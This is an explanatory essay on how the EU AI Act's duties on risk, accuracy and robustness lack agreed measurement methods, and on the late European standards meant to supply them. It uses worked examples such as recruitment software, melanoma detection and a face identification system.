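# Writing AI law before the science to verify compliance exists

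## What it takes to check compliance with a technical law

Technical regulation sets legal conditions for products, such as how much lead a food may contain or how much pollution a car may emit. It works only if someone can check whether a product meets the conditions, and for many products a laboratory test is enough. Some legislators have written conditions for artificial intelligence (AI) before the tests exist. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires certain AI systems to be accurate, robust and acceptably safe, although engineers have not agreed how to measure these properties. Rules in the United States and China have a similar problem, as did older rules on vehicle exhaust, aircraft software and bank capital.

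A company that sells software for sorting job applications must give it an "appropriate level" of robustness, because the AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. Robustness means roughly that the software keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change. To test this, an engineer could feed the software CVs with many spelling mistakes, CVs in an odd layout, CVs from a country missing from the training data, or CVs with instructions hidden in white text. The software may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the whole duty, which specifies no test or passing score. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers applying the Act, notes that the Act does not clearly define the terms either.

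### The four elements of verification

A speed limit shows what it takes to check compliance with a technical law. If the limit is 50 km/h and an officer stops a driver at 58, the charge will hold up in court for four reasons. First, speed is a defined quantity, distance over time. Second, the officer has a measurement method that gives comparable results when different competent people use it, so a colleague with another radar gun would have read much the same figure. Third, the limit sets a threshold that separates compliance from breach. Fourth, the margin of error is known, because somebody has tested the gun and found that it can be off by, say, 3 km/h either way.

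Take these away one at a time and the charge fails in different ways.

If a law doesn't precisely define the quantity it limits, the two sides can agree on every reading and still disagree about whether there was an offence. A driver who does 70 km/h for ten seconds and 40 for the next fifty has averaged 45 over the minute. Whether he broke a 50 km/h limit depends on whether "speed" means the peak or the average.

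Without a way to measure speed, police officers have to judge by eye whether a driver broke a speed limit of 50. If one officer guesses 60 and another guesses 45, a court has no good reason to prefer either guess. The limit is still law and still meaningful, but nobody can show who exceeded it.

If the law requires an "appropriate" speed instead of setting a limit, a driver and an officer can agree that the radar gun correctly read 58 and still disagree about whether the driver complied. The driver might cite the empty road, while the officer cites the nearby school. A better radar gun would not settle this, because they disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

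The speed gun's margin of error matters most when a reading is near the limit. If the gun can be off by up to 3 km/h, a reading of 52 means the true speed is between 49 and 55, which does not prove a breach. A reading of 58 does, because the true speed is at least 55. If the gun could be off by 10, a reading of 58 would not be enough either, and if nobody knows how far off it can be, no reading can prove a breach.

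Legislators can supply some of what is needed to check compliance. A parliament can decide, well or badly, that speed means peak speed and that the limit is 50. But it cannot create a radar gun, or make one accurate, by passing a law. That takes research, which may arrive late or not at all. The division between decisions and research is rough, because choosing a sensible limit also requires knowing what speed does to pedestrians, but it explains why a law can look complete on paper while nobody is able to apply it.

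Food safety rules have the same structure as the speed limit. *Standard Setting*, an explainer on the AI Act by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022, last updated July 2025), gives the example of lead. Experts decide that the risk from a certain food is acceptable if a laboratory test on a representative sample shows less than a fixed number of parts per million. People who know nothing about lead poisoning can then apply the rule. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg doubt that the experts writing standards for high-risk AI will arrive at similar numbers, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with settled product types. They expect that checking an AI system will continue to require expert judgement. If they are right, the checks will not be reliable, because experts do not consistently give the same answer about the same system.

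### Outcome duties, process duties and proxy measures

How much a missing element matters depends on the kind of duty the law imposes. An outcome duty requires a result, such as driving safely or building a system with an appropriate level of robustness, and enforcing it requires someone who can recognise that result. A process duty requires steps, whatever their result, such as having the brakes inspected every year and keeping the certificate. An inspector can enforce it by reading the file, without any way of measuring safety. But compliance with a process duty doesn't guarantee a good result. A driver with complete paperwork can still hit someone, and the recruitment company could document a long and conscientious testing programme for a product that fails on the first unusual CV.

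The AI Act contains both outcome duties and process duties, sometimes within one article. Reaching an appropriate level of accuracy is an outcome duty. Declaring the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use is a process duty. A provider whose product is inaccurate can still fulfil the process duty by declaring the low figure.

Another way round the problem is to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the law is meant to control. The speed limit is a proxy. Its purpose is to prevent deaths and injuries, but an officer cannot observe next week's accidents, so the rule targets speed. This works fairly well because faster cars do more damage, but it gets some cases wrong. A careful driver at 55 on an empty road breaks the limit, while a half-asleep one at 45 does not. A proxy therefore needs evidence beyond the four elements, showing that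 the measured quantity and the real concern move together and continue to do so once people know about the measurement. Drivers, for example, brake for a speed camera and speed up after it. For AI the usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score, and a developer can similarly tune a system to the benchmark.

### How EU product law divides the work

The AI Act takes its legal mechanisms from EU product law, which covers toys, machinery, pressure equipment and much else. Legislators in that field deliberately write duties that specify outcomes. The European Commission's handbook for these laws, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), describes "essential requirements", which are general duties that set the results to attain or the hazards to deal with and leave the technical solution to the manufacturer. These duties are durable because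 authorities judge each product by the technical know-how available when it goes on the market, so a manufacturer can switch to a new material or design without waiting for legislators to amend the law. However, the manufacturer has to analyse the risks of its own product, work out which requirements apply, and document how it has dealt with each.

CEN, one of the three organisations that write European standards, insists in *The 'New Approach'* that essential requirements, though general, are not vague, because their drafters must include enough information for someone to assess whether a product meets them. "An appropriate level of robustness" looks weak by that test because it names a property but leaves open the exact quantity, the method, the threshold and the margin of error.

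The EU system relies on standards to fill the gap. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the Commission's request, that gives an EU law its technical content. The Commission sends the request to CEN, CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical products) or ETSI (for telecommunications), which are independent of the EU institutions. According to Pouget and colleagues, experts whom CEN and CENELEC do not pay write a draft in working groups. The national standards bodies then comment on it and vote, and the organisations publish the result, typically for sale. The Commission then compares the text with its request and with the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

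That citation gives the document its legal force. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities and courts presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In practice, according to the European Commission, the burden of proof moves to the public authority, which must show that the product does not comply. The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers, a limit written into the provision that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. This limit matters because a working group that cannot agree on a contested point may drop it, as Pouget and colleagues observe, and on that point the company has only the text of the law to follow.

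The presumption can also turn a duty to achieve an outcome into a duty to follow a process, if the standard consists mostly of procedures. Something like this seems likely for robustness. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house research centre, concedes that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It instead asks that they provide criteria for choosing robustness measures, conditions for testing, and support for providers who define their own metrics. Two competitors could then follow the same standard, measure different things, and both benefit from the presumption. The engineer at the recruitment company would have better instructions for choosing a test, but the choice would still be hers to make.

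Harmonised standards are voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page, companies may choose another technical solution, but the legal requirements remain mandatory. A manufacturer who does so has to prove that the product meets the essential requirements, according to the *European standards* page from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Once a duty applies, it therefore binds companies even if no standard exists, and every company has to prove compliance without an agreed method. The EU has so far kept AI companies out of that position by postponing the high-risk duties. When the standards ran late, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those duties to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028.

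According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the AI Act also lets the Commission write the technical detail itself, in a "common specification", if two conditions hold. First, no suitable standard is cited in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable time. Second, the standards bodies have refused the Commission's request for a standard, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a standard, and the Commission must repeal it when it cites a standard on the same requirements. It is a little less voluntary than a standard, because a provider who departs from it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This fallback solves the problem of slow committees but not that of a missing measurement method, since Commission officials would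 be drawing on the same unfinished science.

### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems face the most extensive requirements. They include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be transparent with users, and most AI systems have few or no specific duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many different products. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must evaluate them and reduce large-scale risks, and voluntary codes of practice describe how. National market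 surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale, enforce most of the rules on systems. The Commission, through its AI Office, is solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model.

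A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The AI Act defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers in most of the listed fields, including recruitment, assess themselves through "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation approved by a national authority. AI in products that already have their own safety law goes through that law's procedure.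 If that procedure lets a manufacturer assess itself because it has applied harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still do so, provided it also applies standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The lack of a standard therefore affects companies differently. A maker of face recognition software must go to an outside examiner, called a notified body. The recruitment company still judges its own product, using its own test and its own idea of "appropriate", until a market surveillance authority looks into it. A notified body can read the technical documentation, inspect the quality management system and compare the product with others it has seen. These checks are useful, but the notified body, like the provider, has no agreed robustness test to run. Two notified bodies could in good faith reach opposite verdicts on the same system, and for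 most biometric systems the provider can choose which one to use.

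## The duties on risk, accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

The duties that are hardest to check are in Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to find the risks of their product and reduce them to an acceptable level. Article 15 requires the product to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. The Digital Omnibus postponed both articles without changing their wording, but it created a partial exception for AI in products that already have their own safety law. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where such a law protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not also apply.

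### Article 9 and "acceptable" risk

The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a cycle that lasts for the life of the product. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It evaluates these risks and those of reasonably foreseeable misuse. After launch, it adds any risks that show up in monitoring data. It takes measures against the risks and regularly reviews the whole process. Paragraph 3 limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

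For the company that sells software for sorting job applications, one foreseeable risk is that the software ranks women below equally qualified men. A foreseeable misuse is that an employer rejects everyone under a certain score without opening a CV. Under paragraph 5, the company has to eliminate or reduce such risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", for example by retraining the software on better data. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds safeguards, such as a human check on a sample of rejections. It also has to inform its customers and, where appropriate, train them.

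Because some risk always remains, paragraph 5 requires that this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, because it writes the documentation, and an authority may disagree years later. The Act doesn't define a unit of risk either. For a surgical robot, one could count injuries per thousand operations. But to calculate an "overall" risk for the recruitment software, the company would have to add unfair rejections to leaks of personal data, and there is no agreed number of leaks that is as bad as one unfair rejection.

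In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann interprets the phrase using a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The company can at least calculate something under this test. If a human check of every rejection would cost €200,000 a year and save 40 good candidates from wrongful rejection, the company would have to decide whether €5,000 per candidate is grossly disproportionate.

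An authority might not accept this reading. "Technically feasible" does not refer to cost, so a strict authority could demand the human check whatever the price. The drafting history favours the company somewhat, because legislators softened an earlier version that required reduction "as far as possible". The calculation also depends on the figure of 40, which is hard to obtain because nobody finds out how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. Teichmann himself notes that the Act has no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusions on privacy, and that weighing them takes political and ethical judgement.

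Article 9 comes closest to a numerical requirement in paragraph 8, which requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Because the threshold must be set in advance, a provider may not run a test, see a score of 88%, and then announce that the target was 85% all along. An inspector can check this from a dated file. But the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold, so the file shows only whether the provider met its own target. The Act has no figure for judging whether that target was high enough.

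Existing international standards on managing AI risk offer limited help with Article 9. The JRC points out that they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the AI, whereas the article concerns harm to other people.

### Article 15 and its missing numbers

Article 15 first requires a system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

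Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Backup systems are one suggested solution. Providers of systems that keep learning after the sale must also limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. For example, recruitment software that retrains on the people it recommended last year could get steadily more biased.

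Paragraph 5 lists attacks that corrupt training data, tamper with ready-made components, use inputs designed to make the model fail, or target confidentiality.

The following words in the two articles have no metric or threshold attached to them.

| Paragraph | Wording | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9(2) | "reasonably foreseeable" risks and misuse | How likely or well known a risk must be |
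| 9(5) | residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | The unit of risk, the limit and the judge |
| 9(5)(a) | "in as far as technically feasible" | Whether cost counts |
| 9(8) | "metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Which metrics, and what values |
| 15(1) | "appropriate level" | The quantity, the method and the pass mark |
| 15(1) | "perform consistently" | How much variation is too much |
| 15(4) | "as resilient as possible" | Which faults, and how much resilience is enough |
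| 15(5) | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Which attacks, and how strong |

The legislators knew that measurement methods were missing. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology (measurement) authorities to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This duty is weak because the Commission only has to encourage the work, and paragraph 2 sets no deadline. But the duty in paragraph 1 applies whether or not any benchmark is ready. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, add that the Act leaves open what counts as an appropriate benchmark and who should create and maintain it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, could not establish whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

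### Why one test cannot measure robustness

Tamponi and colleagues cite a technical report from the international standards bodies that defines a robust AI system as one that performs equally well whatever happens. No system could meet that definition. A common alternative is that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, but it does not specify which changes are small or which outputs matter. Tamponi and colleagues therefore ask separately what has to stay stable and what the system has to withstand.

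Robustness requires some measure of performance to stay stable, and the right measure depends on the system's task. Two common ones are precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of real positives that the system finds. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs high precision, because letting through one violent video is worse than leaving out a few harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prefer high recall and accept some false alerts. A system can keep its precision under difficult conditions while its recall falls sharply, and whether that counts as robust depends on which of the two its users need.

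According to Tamponi and colleagues, the changes a system has to withstand depend on its use, its data and its type of model. The use determines what is likely to go wrong. A hospital, for example, may have a different kind of scanner from the one that produced the training data, or may use a different radiation dose. The type of data determines which changes testers can make. They can blur an image or add fog to it, while in text they can introduce typos, substitute synonyms or change the style. The type of model matters because different designs fail in different ways.

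Tamponi and colleagues compare two similar-looking studies in which researchers used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the network with six methods of manipulating tissue images, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams reported how well the network separated sick from healthy cases before and after the change. Each test suited its purpose, but a good result in one would not reassure a doctor who needed the other, because withstanding manipulated images is no evidence that a network trained on Chinese patients works on American ones.

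This comparison also shows the main division in robustness research, between natural changes and deliberate manipulation. Natural changes, such as a dirty lens or a new group of patients, happen without anyone intending them. In deliberate manipulation, someone looks for the input most likely to cause a mistake. A tester can estimate how often fog occurs and average over it, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random and may repeat a trick that works. The "probabilistic thresholds" of Article 9 therefore suit natural changes better than attacks.

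The law also treats the two differently. Researchers call both robustness, but Article 15 lists manipulated inputs under cybersecurity. Through the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a rule to the AI Act under which some systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The rule doesn't cover robustness, so a company may have to satisfy different rules depending on whether a failure counts as a robustness or security problem.

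A model's score on one robustness test is weak evidence of how it would score on another. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, improved accuracy but made some models easier to attack. In other work they cite, developers had used poor-quality data to harden models against attacks, and tests with a weaker attack made these models look more robust than they were.

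### What a proof of robustness covers

For some systems, engineers can replace testing with mathematical proof. They take one image and set a limit on how far it may change, for example that no pixel's brightness may differ by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They then prove that no change within the limit alters the system's answer. In symbols, if f is the system, x the image and ε the limit, then f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. This is a stronger guarantee than testing, which covers only some of these images.

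However, the guarantee is narrow. It doesn't cover moving a photograph one pixel to the left, which no human would notice but which can turn a dark pixel at the edge of a face into a bright one, a change of perhaps 150 steps. It doesn't cover a new camera or a beard either. Each proof applies to only one image, so proofs for every image in the test set guarantee nothing about a new image. And a proof establishes only that the system's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

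### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the Commission's request for standards defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. The request warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers, which looks easier to measure.

The distinction matters in detecting skin cancer, for example. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app whose makers say it detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The invented figures below illustrate this for 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma.

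| System | Melanomas found | False alarms | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 | 499 | 95.0% |
| B | 10 of 20 | 10 | 99.8% |
| C (always "no melanoma") | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% |

System C is as good as B and better than A if they are ranked by the share of correct answers, which is absurd. The developer therefore first has to choose a metric. A is far better on recall, with 95% against 50% for B, but B is better on precision, with 50% against less than 4% for A.

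The developer then has to balance the metrics. Compared with B, system A finds nine more cancers at the price of 489 more false alarms, or about 54 per cancer. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 54 unnecessary appointments should prefer A. Developers often avoid stating such a judgement by combining precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

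The parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With the usual β of 1, system B scores 0.50 and system A scores 0.07. System A scores higher only if β is above 5. A reader who sees only the final F-score cannot easily tell how it trades off precision and recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore recommend that providers report metrics separately.

The test images must also resemble those the system will be used on, because melanoma can look different in different populations. A test set can have the right proportions of women and of black patients but still include too few black women to measure performance for them. If the data include several photographs of one patient, the developer should put them all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the test does not show how the system performs on new patients.

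The last choice is the threshold the system must meet. It could be set by comparison with a human doctor, but then someone has to choose between an average doctor and the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's role. If the system replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that it should outperform dermatologists. If it only adds a check to visits to a general practitioner, a lower threshold may be enough. As with robustness, the JRC accepts that standards may have to let the provider choose the metric and the threshold for some systems.

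### High averages and arbitrary individual results

A system can pass on all these points and still treat an individual arbitrarily. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. Two CV-sorting models might each be right about 90 applicants in 100 but wrong about a different ten. If one model rejects an applicant and the other accepts them, the result depends on which model the company happened to sell. The two models may differ only in the random numbers that the developer used in training.

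To measure this, Frohnapfel and colleagues collect models whose accuracy lies within a set margin of the best one. They run each model on the same person's case and calculate the share of models in the minority, which they call the conflict ratio. It is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. On a dataset about American defendants, 500 simple models gave conflicting results for 48% of the people. An exhaustive search produced more than two million models and raised the figure to 52%.

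These percentages look worse than they are. A person is counted if even one model disagrees with the rest, so the 48% can include people about whom almost all the models agree. The percentages also depend on how much less accurate than the best model the others can be. In an experiment on employment data, the best model was right in 77.6% of cases, and the researchers included models up to ten percentage points less accurate. A stricter margin could lower the share of people about whom the models disagree, but not raise it. Even so, models with the same average accuracy can make their mistakes about different people.

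Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already requires attention to this, because its rules on documentation and instructions mention performance for "specific persons". That reading is open to doubt, because the documentation rule adds "or groups of persons" and a provider rarely knows which individuals its customers will assess. The researchers recognise this lack of knowledge and propose that providers give customers a tool for calculating the conflict ratio, so that a human can decide the disputed cases. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true conflict, 200 models were enough for a good estimate. Training that many takes little computing power for the small models in this experiment, but few companies could afford to retrain a large neural network 200 times.

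### An invented identity check

A hypothetical company sells a system that identifies people by comparing a face on camera with a database of photographs. In this example, the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. The company tests it on 2,000 clean images, on blurred copies of them, and on copies that an expert has manipulated to cause as many mistakes as possible within a fixed limit on how much each pixel may change. The system names the right person in 96% of the clean images, 91% of the blurred ones and 62% of the manipulated ones.

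Statistics can show how far chance might have affected these figures. For the clean images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percentage points either way. If the test images are a fair sample of those in use, the true figure probably lies between 95.1% and 96.9%. The margin is about 1.3 points for the blurred images and 2.1 points for the manipulated ones, so chance does not explain the differences between the three results. With 8,000 images, the company could halve each margin.

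But testing more images would not show which figure Article 15 refers to. The company may cite the 96% for clear images, because its cameras usually take clear pictures. A customer with an outdoor gate may care more about the 91% for blurred ones. If one image in ten is blurred, the average is 95.5%, but that leaves out attacks. An airport worried about impostors would look at the 62% under attack, and even that may be too high, because a more skilful attacker could find mistakes that the expert missed. A mathematical proof could set a lower bound. If engineers proved that the system names the right person in at least 40% of the images whatever an attacker does within the same limit, the true worst case for this test set would lie between 40% and 62%.

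The company complies with the rule on prior thresholds if it wrote down a target of 95% on clean images before the test, since it scored 96%. It must also declare its accuracy in the instructions, where it can truthfully print 96%. As Frohnapfel and colleagues quote them, the rules on instructions also cover the level of robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested". A company may therefore benefit from testing less, because a competitor that never hired the expert would have no 62% figure to disclose. An authority could object that the competitor ignored a foreseeable attack, but it would then have to say which attacks a company must test, because the Act does not list them.

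### The case for open wording

There is a good argument for the Act's open wording. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe its difficulties in detail but still conclude that uniform metrics and thresholds cannot work for a law that covers so many uses. A pass mark of 95% might be too low for a system that replaces a dermatologist, and it might have no clear meaning for one that sorts CVs, since recruiters disagree about who the best candidate is. The Act also ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without an amendment. Tamponi and colleagues observe that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, so a test written into the Act in 2024 would soon have been out of date.

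This is a strong argument against putting a number in the Act itself, but it gives little support for having no number anywhere. Food law can leave the limit for lead to experts because a laboratory can measure lead. Robustness has no such agreed test, and competent people could defend three different figures for the identity check.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise in which general standards would define the terms and a separate standard for each field would list the changes that systems in that field must withstand. For identity checks, the list might include blur, poor light and printed masks. The standards bodies would also keep a collection of recommended tests and update it as methods improve. Companies would then at least run comparable tests.

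Somebody would still have to decide which scores are high enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards bodies not to do this, because European standard-setters usually avoid contested value judgements. The provider would then make the choice, which an enforcement authority could later review. The authority could decide that 62% was too low and impose a fine, which can reach €15 million, even though nobody had published a figure for the provider to aim for.

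## The missing European standards and the postponed deadlines

A provider that wants to know in advance which score is high enough would look in a harmonised standard. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act on 22 May 2023, according to a letter from the European Ombudsman opening an inquiry into the process (Anjinho, 2025). The first standard gained legal force in October 2026 and covers how a company manages quality. Work on a robustness standard is at an early stage, and the EU has postponed the duties that were meant to rely on it.

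### From the request to the first standard

The European Commission's request for standards went to CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Legislators had not yet agreed on the AI Act, so the request relied on the Commission's proposal. In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with a new one for the final law.

The original deadline for the standards was 30 April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft, according to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. The committee missed the April deadline and then a target of August 2025. adamleonsmith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reported that CEN and CENELEC now expected to adopt the standards in 2026.

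The standards bodies changed their procedures in the autumn. On 30 September their technical board postponed all new AI projects that did not directly serve the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The bodies made more far-reaching changes two weeks later.

A draft European standard normally has to pass two votes. In the first stage, the enquiry, the national standards bodies gather comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft. They vote again on the final text after the draft is revised. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an exception that the boards made in mid-October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft approved in the enquiry could skip the final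 vote. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Skipping the vote saves time but weakens the enquiry, because the committee then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. If a hospital points out that a required test does not work on its scanners, the first version could keep the mistake and still give companies a presumption of conformity. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard. ETUC reports that the Commission will also assess each requested draft before the enquiry, but its officials may know less about scanners than the hospital does.

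CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first finished standard on 30 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

### Where the robustness standard went

The table shows the latest known stage of the main standards for high-risk systems. "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft.

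| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft for sale in Germany dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
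| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project opened in August 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

The July entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. It lists 18 published JTC 21 standards, including one on the competence of professional AI ethicists, and 35 in development. The cybersecurity standard is now scheduled to miss the late 2026 target, since iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

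StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, describes robustness as part of a single "trustworthiness framework" that also covered logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. JTC 21 later divided the framework into parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" but describes a standard on transparency. Accuracy is now in Part 4, whose scope appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is in Part 5. DIN dates the start of the Part 5 project to 4 August 2026 and lists neither a draft nor a delivery date.

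The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when Part 5 could be ready. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is dated October 2025, and the Commission cited the finished standard a year later. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk-management standard in about May 2027, seven months before the duties on recruitment software and similar systems begin, and the transparency standard in about January 2028, a month after they begin. To be in time, the robustness draft would have to go to enquiry in December 2026, only four months after the project opened. The experts had already worked on robustness in the larger project before August, but the recruitment company should still expect to face its robustness duty without a harmonised standard.

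### What the standards require

EN 18286 specifies a quality management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Such a system is a company's internal rules on matters such as who tests a product, who approves its release and how staff handle complaints. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the drafters designed the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The presumption of conformity covers only this system, so the recruitment company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell software that ranks a good candidate last because of a spelling mistake.

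CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Providers must write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and test the system. They must then judge each residual risk and, in a separate step, the overall residual risk. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so providers must set objective criteria themselves.

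Suppose the recruitment company decides that its software may wrongly reject one qualified applicant in 1,000 because of an unusual CV layout, while a competitor allows one in 100. Both could follow the draft if they justified their criteria, and the standard would give an inspector no figure for deciding that one in 100 was too many. The draft is still better than Article 9 alone, because each company would have to explain its limit and an inspector could examine the explanation. An annex gives guidance on the evidence for such criteria.

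The cybersecurity draft looks more like a test because, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it offers objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. If someone has already set the goal, two examiners might therefore agree on whether a defence works.

Some of the other projects deal with measurement directly. The Luxembourg data sheet lists a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems and a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Engineers therefore have written methods to choose from, but they have not agreed which ones the AI Act requires or which results are good enough.

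The risk-management draft also fits poorly with the European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards. Under these criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product, not for the company's competence or resources. The draft has sections on management responsibilities and staff competence, and it leaves the acceptable level of risk to each company. A strict reviewer could object to all of this. But Article 9 itself requires a process, and the Commission has already cited EN 18286, which is entirely about how a company organises its work. The Commission will probably accept procedures where the Act requires them. It would have less reason to accept them for robustness, which is a property of the product.

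A management standard came first, which matters because its drafters could finish it without agreeing how robust any system should be. JTC 21 approved the project around September 2024, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). It was already planning the standards on risk management and trustworthiness, but the newer project overtook both. The drafters could not just adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, because the Commission had found that its concept of risk and its aim were different. But they could draw on decades of quality management in other industries.

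### Why the standards are late

Missing science partly explains the delays. The Commission requested standards in areas with no existing state of the art, as adamleonsmith points out. JTC 21's separation of robustness from subjects such as logging supports this, since a company can document those subjects without a new measurement method. The call for experts also suggests that the committee lacked people who could supply the requirements. But missing science cannot explain why EN 18286 appeared 15 months after the original deadline.

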